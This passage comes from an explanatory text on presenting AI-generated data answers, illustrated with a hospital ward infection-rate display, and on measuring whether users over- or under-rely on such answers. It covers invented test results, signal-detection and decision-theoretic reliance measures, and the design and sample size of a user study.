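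People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't, so they may do least for the users who are least inclined to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that forcing people to think reduced their reliance on correct as well as incorrect advice. Some under-reliance may therefore replace the over-reliance.

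VArify uses a gentler version, which first shows a summary of the evidence and then reveals the answer when the user ticks a box to confirm that they have reviewed the summary. One of the six food scientists looked for answers in the diagram before ticking the box, as the designers had hoped. Another found the order confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. People who use the tool every day might also learn to tick the box without reading the summary.

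A prompt is more useful if it gives people something to compare with the answer. The tool could ask the nurse which ward she expects to have the higher rate, or roughly how many infections she expects. The analyst who doubted a count of 2,800 flights had an expectation like this, which led them to look for the mistake. The question should take a few seconds to answer and appear only when a wrong answer from the tool would have serious consequences, because people who are asked 30 times a day will probably start typing answers without thinking.

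### Redesigning the answer about the hospital wards

Suppose that the nurse's original display had two mistakes. Its summary says, "Ward A had the higher infection rate in September, with 21 infections." The table below it lists 12 infections for Ward A and 9 for Ward B, and a bar graph shows the same two counts. A designer could improve it in seven steps:

1. Have code copy the figures into the summary and label the bars. The summary now gives 12 infections. This removes a rendering error, the misstated number, and makes swapped labels on the graph less likely. The answer is still Ward A.
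2. Add the patient-days and the rate to the table, and plot the rate instead of the count. The table now gives 5.0 infections per 1,000 patient-days for Ward A and 7.5 for Ward B, which contradicts the summary. This exposes a shared error, the comparison of counts instead of rates.
3. Print the dates and filters from the query itself. If the query had left out the last day or included the wrong wards, the nurse could see it here.
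4. Let her click on a count to see the records. If the query had counted someone twice because of two tests, the same patient number would appear twice in the list.
5. Show a total from the laboratory beside the ward's own total. The laboratory has 12 positive tests for Ward B, so the ward may have failed to record three infections. No query of the ward's records could have found them.
6. Run the query again with another reasonable definition. The nurse didn't say whether she meant all infections or only those that patients caught on the ward. If the two definitions point to different wards, the tool should show both results, which addresses the ambiguity in her question.
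7. If she is about to send the infection-control team to a ward, ask which one she expects before showing the answer. This addresses automation bias, because it gives her a reason to stop if the answer surprises her.

After these changes, the summary could read: "Ward B had the higher infection rate in September, at 7.5 per 1,000 patient-days against 5.0 in Ward A. If you count only infections caught on the ward, Ward A was higher." The table would support both statements:

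| Ward | Patient-days | All infections | Rate per 1,000 | Caught on the ward | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 12 | 5.0 | 8 | 3.3 |
| B | 1,200 | 9 | 7.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

A note under the table would read, "The table covers all days from 1 to 30 September. The laboratory lists three more infections for Ward B than the ward recorded." If patients caught all three on the ward, Ward B's rate on the narrower definition would be 5.0, and Ward B would have the higher rate on both definitions. The nurse would then know which three records to look for before deciding where to send the team.

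The table has ten figures where the original had two, and crowding makes a display harder to read. VizCopilot's designers chose to show their map all the time because people often don't realise that they need to check, but they admit that it can overwhelm newcomers. Here, the lists of records can stay hidden until the nurse clicks to see them. The rates, the second definition and the laboratory's total should stay in view, since any of them could change which ward the nurse chooses.

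## Measuring whether people rely on the answers appropriately

The redesigned ward display ought to help the nurse, but its designer can't be sure without testing it on people, and the result may depend on what the test measures. Imagine a test with 100 questions, each with two possible answers, such as which of two wards had the higher infection rate. The AI is right on 80 of them. One group sees its answers as text only, and the other sees text, a table and a graph. Anyone who rejects the AI's answer gives the other one, so rejecting a wrong answer always leads to a right decision. These are the invented results for an average member of each group:

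| | Text only | Three formats |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 78% |

Going by the last row, the team would choose three formats. Going by the middle row, it might not.

### What trust ratings, satisfaction and accuracy leave out

A trust questionnaire can't show by itself whether people trust a tool appropriately, because it doesn't measure how reliable the tool is. If users of three formats all rate their trust in the tool at 6 out of 7, their trust could be too high, too low or about right.

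Ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more tended to follow its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it (a correlation of 0.425). People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, so a display that gets people to check might receive lower ratings.

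Some studies ask people about their future behaviour instead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a chat assistant, asked people how willing they would be to rely on each system for later tasks. Their answers may help predict whether they would use a system again, but not whether they would accept its wrong answers. Satisfaction ratings can even be misleading, as when people gave the worst ratings to the cognitive forcing designs that reduced over-reliance most.

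Counting how often people agree with the AI doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. In an example from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), an AI is right on seven cases out of ten and a person accepts seven of its answers. All ten decisions are correct if the person accepts the seven right answers, but only four are correct if the accepted answers include all three wrong ones.

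Final accuracy mixes two effects, which a simple formula separates:

final accuracy − AI accuracy = wrong answers rejected − right answers rejected

Text-only users rejected wrong answers that made up 10% of all answers and right answers that made up 16%, so their final accuracy was six percentage points below the AI's 80%. For users of three formats, the figures were 6% and 8%, and their accuracy was two points below the AI's. As in the used-car experiment, accepting more answers, both right and wrong, improved accuracy because most of them were right.

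If each group accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, three formats would lead to more correct decisions than text alone only when the AI was right on more than two-thirds of the questions. If the AI were right on half, text-only users would make 65% of decisions correctly and users of three formats 60%.

### Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest remedy is to report the two kinds of mistake separately:

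- over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers shown
- under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers shown

With three formats, the over-reliance rate rises from 50% to 70% and the under-reliance rate falls from 20% to 10%. As a share of all 100 answers, over-reliance rises from 10% to 14%, but this increase looks smaller only because few of the answers are wrong.

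Many studies report only some of the measures needed to judge appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported final accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only eight under-reliance. If a study leaves out under-reliance, a display can look good merely because it makes people suspicious of every answer.

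### Judgements made before the advice

An over-reliance rate doesn't show whether the AI caused the mistake. Someone who accepts a wrong answer might have given the same answer without any help. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures in 2023 that require people to answer first, see the AI's answer and then decide again:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
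- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose that people in both groups would have answered 60% of the questions correctly by themselves, whether or not the AI was right. They start with the wrong answer on 32 of the 80 questions that the AI gets right, and with the right answer on 12 of the 20 that it gets wrong. If nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the earlier results give these values:

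| | Text only | Three formats |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 16 of 32 (50%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| RSR | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Text-only users accepted ten wrong answers from the AI, but they had already given eight of those answers themselves. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice, compared with six times for users of the three-format display.

RAIR and RSR can also change independently. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary of Schemmer's experiment, explanations made people adopt right advice more often without making them adopt wrong advice more often.

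These measures ignore every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can infer reliance from those cases (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may stick to their first answer, and that in much real work they never give one. A nurse, for example, asks the tool about infection rates because she hasn't worked them out. Designers also ask people to guess first to reduce over-reliance, so measuring reliance this way could change it. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people to decide and then revise.

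Using a separate control group can avoid this problem. For some of its data, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who had AI advice with people who worked without it, and divides the actual change in their decisions by the largest possible change. In the invented test, people working alone would get 48 of the 80 questions right, and text-only users got 64, a gain of 16 out of a possible 32, which is the same 50% as before. The method gives averages for groups, not for individuals, and requires the groups to be alike.

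### The gap between confidence and accuracy

Researchers can measure calibration more directly by asking after each decision, "How likely is it that your decision is right?" and subtracting the percentage of correct decisions from the average reply. If text-only users reply 76% on average and are right 74% of the time, they are overconfident by two percentage points. If users who see all three formats reply 90% on average and are right 78% of the time, they are more accurate but worse calibrated, because they are overconfident by 12 points.

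The wording of the question matters because "How confident are you in this tool?" measures something else, and a rating of 6 out of 7 can't be subtracted from a percentage.

An average gap of zero between confidence and accuracy doesn't prove good calibration either, as LinkQ's uneven accuracy showed. Sorting decisions into bands by confidence shows whether about 90% of those made with 90% confidence were correct. It also helps to compare average confidence in correct decisions with average confidence in mistakes.

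### Signal detection

Signal detection theory was developed to study how people tell a signal from background noise. Applied to AI answers, it measures how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones separately from how willing they are to accept answers in general. It assumes that each answer gives the reader some impression of being right. This impression is stronger on average for right answers, but its strength varies, following overlapping bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. The reader accepts any answer whose impression is stronger than a threshold.

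The measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(90%) = 1.28. A d′ of zero means that the reader can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. The position of the threshold is

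c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

A negative c shows a tendency to accept, and the further it falls below zero, the stronger the tendency.

| | Text only | Three formats |
|---|---|---|
| z(right answers accepted) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| z(wrong answers accepted) | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| c | −0.42 | −0.90 |

Most of the change is in c, the threshold for accepting an answer. Users of three formats were much more willing to accept answers and slightly worse at choosing which to accept. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement miss this kind of shift in the threshold.

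The fall in d′ from 0.84 to 0.76 deserves little weight. Even if everyone in a group were equally good at spotting errors, a study would need roughly 280 people per group, each judging all 100 answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. The gap between the two acceptance rates falls more sharply, from 30 percentage points to 20, but part of that fall is an artefact, because the gap has to shrink when people accept nearly every answer and both rates approach 100%.

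Researchers can also calculate d′ using only the cases where the person's own answer differed from the AI's, as *Beyond AI advice* does. This excludes cases where the AI merely confirmed what the person already thought. In the invented test, it lowers d′ further, from 0.97 to 0.67.

Calculating d′ assumes two bell curves, which is a weakness when errors differ in kind. A rendering error, such as a summary that contradicts the table beside it, may look obviously wrong, while a shared error, such as a query that counts infections instead of calculating a rate, may look perfect. A single d′ for both could hide that people got better at catching rendering errors and worse at catching shared ones, so a study should calculate d′ separately for each kind.

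A sign that separates right answers from wrong ones can greatly improve people's accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with 110 people that varied how well the AI's confidence did this. The main comparison held the AI's own accuracy at 66%. After advice, people were right 67% of the time when the AI's confidence was uninformative, and 78% when it distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

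### Separating how much people rely from which answers they choose

If all the evidence on the screen supports an answer, accepting it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues against judging reliance only by whether the answer was right. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often the AI and the person are right in similar cases.

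The framework looks at cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's. The reliance level is the share of these in which the person chooses the AI's answer. It then compares four scores:

- R₀, the baseline, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person's own answer.
- R is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who picks whichever answer is likelier to be right in each case.
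- Rₘ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to choose the AI as often as the real person did, but picks the best cases in which to do it.
- B is the real person's score.

The shortfall from R to B then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from choosing the AI's answer too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from choosing it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by R − R₀, the most that combining human and AI answers could gain, makes the losses comparable across experiments.

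In the invented test, people disagree with the AI on 44 questions. The AI is right on 32 of them and the person on 12. Suppose that the evidence on the screen, read perfectly, supports the AI on 30 of the 44, all of which the AI got right, and supports the person on the other 14, of which the person got 12 right. An ideal decision-maker would get those 42 right, plus the 48 that both got right from the start, so R is 90%. R₀ is 80%, the score from always following the AI.

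| | Text only | Three formats |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which people chose the AI | 18 of 44 | 30 of 44 |
| Real score (B) | 74% | 78% |
| Best score from choosing the AI that often (Rₘ) | 78% | 90% |
| Reliance loss | 12 points, or 1.2 | None |
| Discrimination loss | 4 points, or 0.4 | 12 points, or 1.2 |

Users of three formats chose the AI exactly as often as they should have, but in six cases they chose it when they should not have. They need something on the screen that shows which answers to doubt, because telling them to trust the tool less would not fix this. Text-only users chose the AI less often than they should have, even though they accepted half of its wrong answers. In this framework, "over-reliance" therefore means choosing the AI too often overall, not accepting a single wrong answer.

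Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. On the logic questions from the law-school test in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews was a poor test of whether people and AI could do better together, because the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from combining the two. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

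The framework has limits, several of which Guo and colleagues acknowledge. It treats every decision as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't fit questions with numerical answers, where people may settle on a number between the two. Using it also requires knowing what the person would have answered alone. The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with text documents, so they calculate an upper limit that fits the data too closely and a lower limit that groups similar cases together. They also concede that a remedy for one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

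The losses can also mislead in other ways. A person who never chooses the AI has no discrimination loss, so a low figure can reflect caution instead of skill. The ideal decision-maker reads everything instantly, whereas a nurse with two minutes might be right to skip a table. The ideal score, R, also depends on what the display contains. Adding the patient-days could raise R because they are new evidence, so a better display might produce a larger loss even while people's decisions improve. Designers should report the raw scores alongside the losses.

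### A study that would test the design idea

A study should test whether people who see an answer as text, a table and a graph judge it better than people who see fewer formats. This requires seven displays: each format alone, each pair, and all three together. All seven should give the same numbers, to avoid the problem in the intensive-care experiments, where the text and graphs held different information. An eighth display should test the main alternative, text with one extra line giving the denominators, dates and filters. All participants should be able to open the underlying records, so that those who see only one format can check the answer too.

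The participants should be people who use such data at work. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers. Each participant would use one display for 100 two-choice questions, spread over five weekly sessions, and state their confidence in each decision. A control group would answer from the records without AI, so the researchers could estimate RAIR and RSR without asking the other participants to answer each question before seeing the AI's answer.

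The errors should be about as common as in a real tool, for example ten wrong queries in 100 answers, plus five misstated summaries and five mislabelled graphs in the displays that include them. The table can stay faithful to the query, as it probably would if ordinary code built it. Each planted error should change which answer appears to be right, and each type needs a different comparison:

| Planted error | Displays to compare | What the comparison tests |
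|---|---|---|
| The query counts infections instead of calculating a rate | All eight | Whether extra formats help people catch a shared error or make it more convincing |
| The summary names the wrong ward | Text alone, and text with a table, a graph or both | Whether a second format exposes a rendering error |
| The graph swaps the ward labels | Graph alone, and graph with text, a table or both | Whether text or a table exposes a rendering error in a graph |
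| The graph swaps the ward labels, but the summary is right | Text alone, and text with a graph | Whether a faulty graph talks people out of a right answer |

Mistakes in the last row are a downside of adding a format, and researchers would miss them if they planted errors only in the summary.

The same question should appear with an error for some participants and without one for others. Otherwise, participants might miss an error only because the question is hard. In Mishra and colleagues' statistical model of the used-car decisions, for example, accuracy varied a great deal between cars but hardly at all between participants. Their model allowed for both kinds of variation, and a study of data displays should do the same, with a large pool of questions as well as many people.

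To help explain the results, the software can log which records each person opens and how long each decision takes. Clicks can't show whether someone compared a summary with a table already on the screen, so some participants should also wear eye trackers. After a few answers, the researchers could hide the display and ask participants what the table showed, to identify those who looked at it without taking it in.

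The evaluation should also count the time people spend on each answer. If showing all three formats adds ten seconds per answer, 100 answers take nearly 17 minutes longer, which costs about £5.60 at £20 an hour. If people catch two more errors in that time, each error costs about £2.80 to find. That is good value if a mistake would send an infection-control team to the wrong ward, but poor value if it would only make a staff rota slightly worse.

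Repeated sessions would show whether people check answers less over time. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure one-off interactions and rarely track how reliance changes with use. A display that helps people catch errors on the first day because it is new may no longer help by the fifth week.

### How many people the study needs

Over-reliance can be measured only on wrong answers, and each person sees few of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, a study needs about 385 decisions on wrong answers for each display. If each person sees ten wrong answers, that would take 39 people if their decisions were independent. However, some people check habitually and others don't, so one person's decisions are correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many decisions, or about 108 people per display. Eight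 displays and a control group would take roughly 970 people, about three times the average of 309 in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

The used-car experiment had fewer wrong cases. Each of its 240 participants saw about four pieces of wrong advice, which gives about 240 wrong cases per group. By the same arithmetic, these are worth only about 150 independent decisions, so comparing two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more in over-reliance. For overall accuracy, Mishra and colleagues calculated that they could detect a difference of 3.7 points between halves of the sample, or 5.9 between single groups.

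Participants who keep finding mistakes become vigilant, so planting more errors instead of recruiting more people would produce results that no longer reflect ordinary use. The study could start smaller, with about 325 people and three displays: text alone, all three formats, and text with the extra line of evidence.

An individual's d′ is also unstable when they see few wrong answers. If someone accepts all four of the wrong answers they see, z(100%) is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, which turns four out of four into 90%. But with four wrong answers, accepting one more or one fewer still changes a person's d′ by at least 0.5, about six times the difference in the invented test. Analysing everyone's decisions together is better.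 A probit regression does this using the same bell curve, and d′ is its estimate of how much being right raises an answer's chance of acceptance. The regression can also allow for differences between people and between questions.

### Results that would count for and against the idea

The researchers should choose their main comparison and thresholds before collecting data. The thresholds below are only suggestions, and a hospital might choose stricter ones than a café.

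| Measure | Would count for three formats | Would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | At least ten points lower than with the best single format | Unchanged or higher |
| Under-reliance | No more than five points higher | Rises about as much as over-reliance falls |
| Signal detection | d′ rises | Only c changes |
| Confidence | Closer to accuracy | Rises without a matching rise in accuracy |
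| Inspection | People who catch errors have looked at the conflicting figures | People rarely look at a second format |
| Last session | Most of the benefit remains | The benefit has gone |

A rise in final accuracy wouldn't by itself support either side. Failing to find a difference wouldn't count against the idea if the margin of error still included a ten-point improvement.

Showing answers in three formats is quite likely to help people catch misstated summaries but also lead them to accept more wrong queries. Suppose that 100 answers include five misstated summaries and ten wrong queries. If the three formats cut acceptance of the misstated summaries from 80% to 30%, people would catch 2.5 more errors. If the matching displays also raised acceptance of the wrong queries from 50% to 75%, people would miss 2.5 more, so the formats would help with rendering errors without making the tool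 safer overall. If the extra line of evidence helped people catch more of the wrong queries than the table and graph together did, the designer should add the line first.
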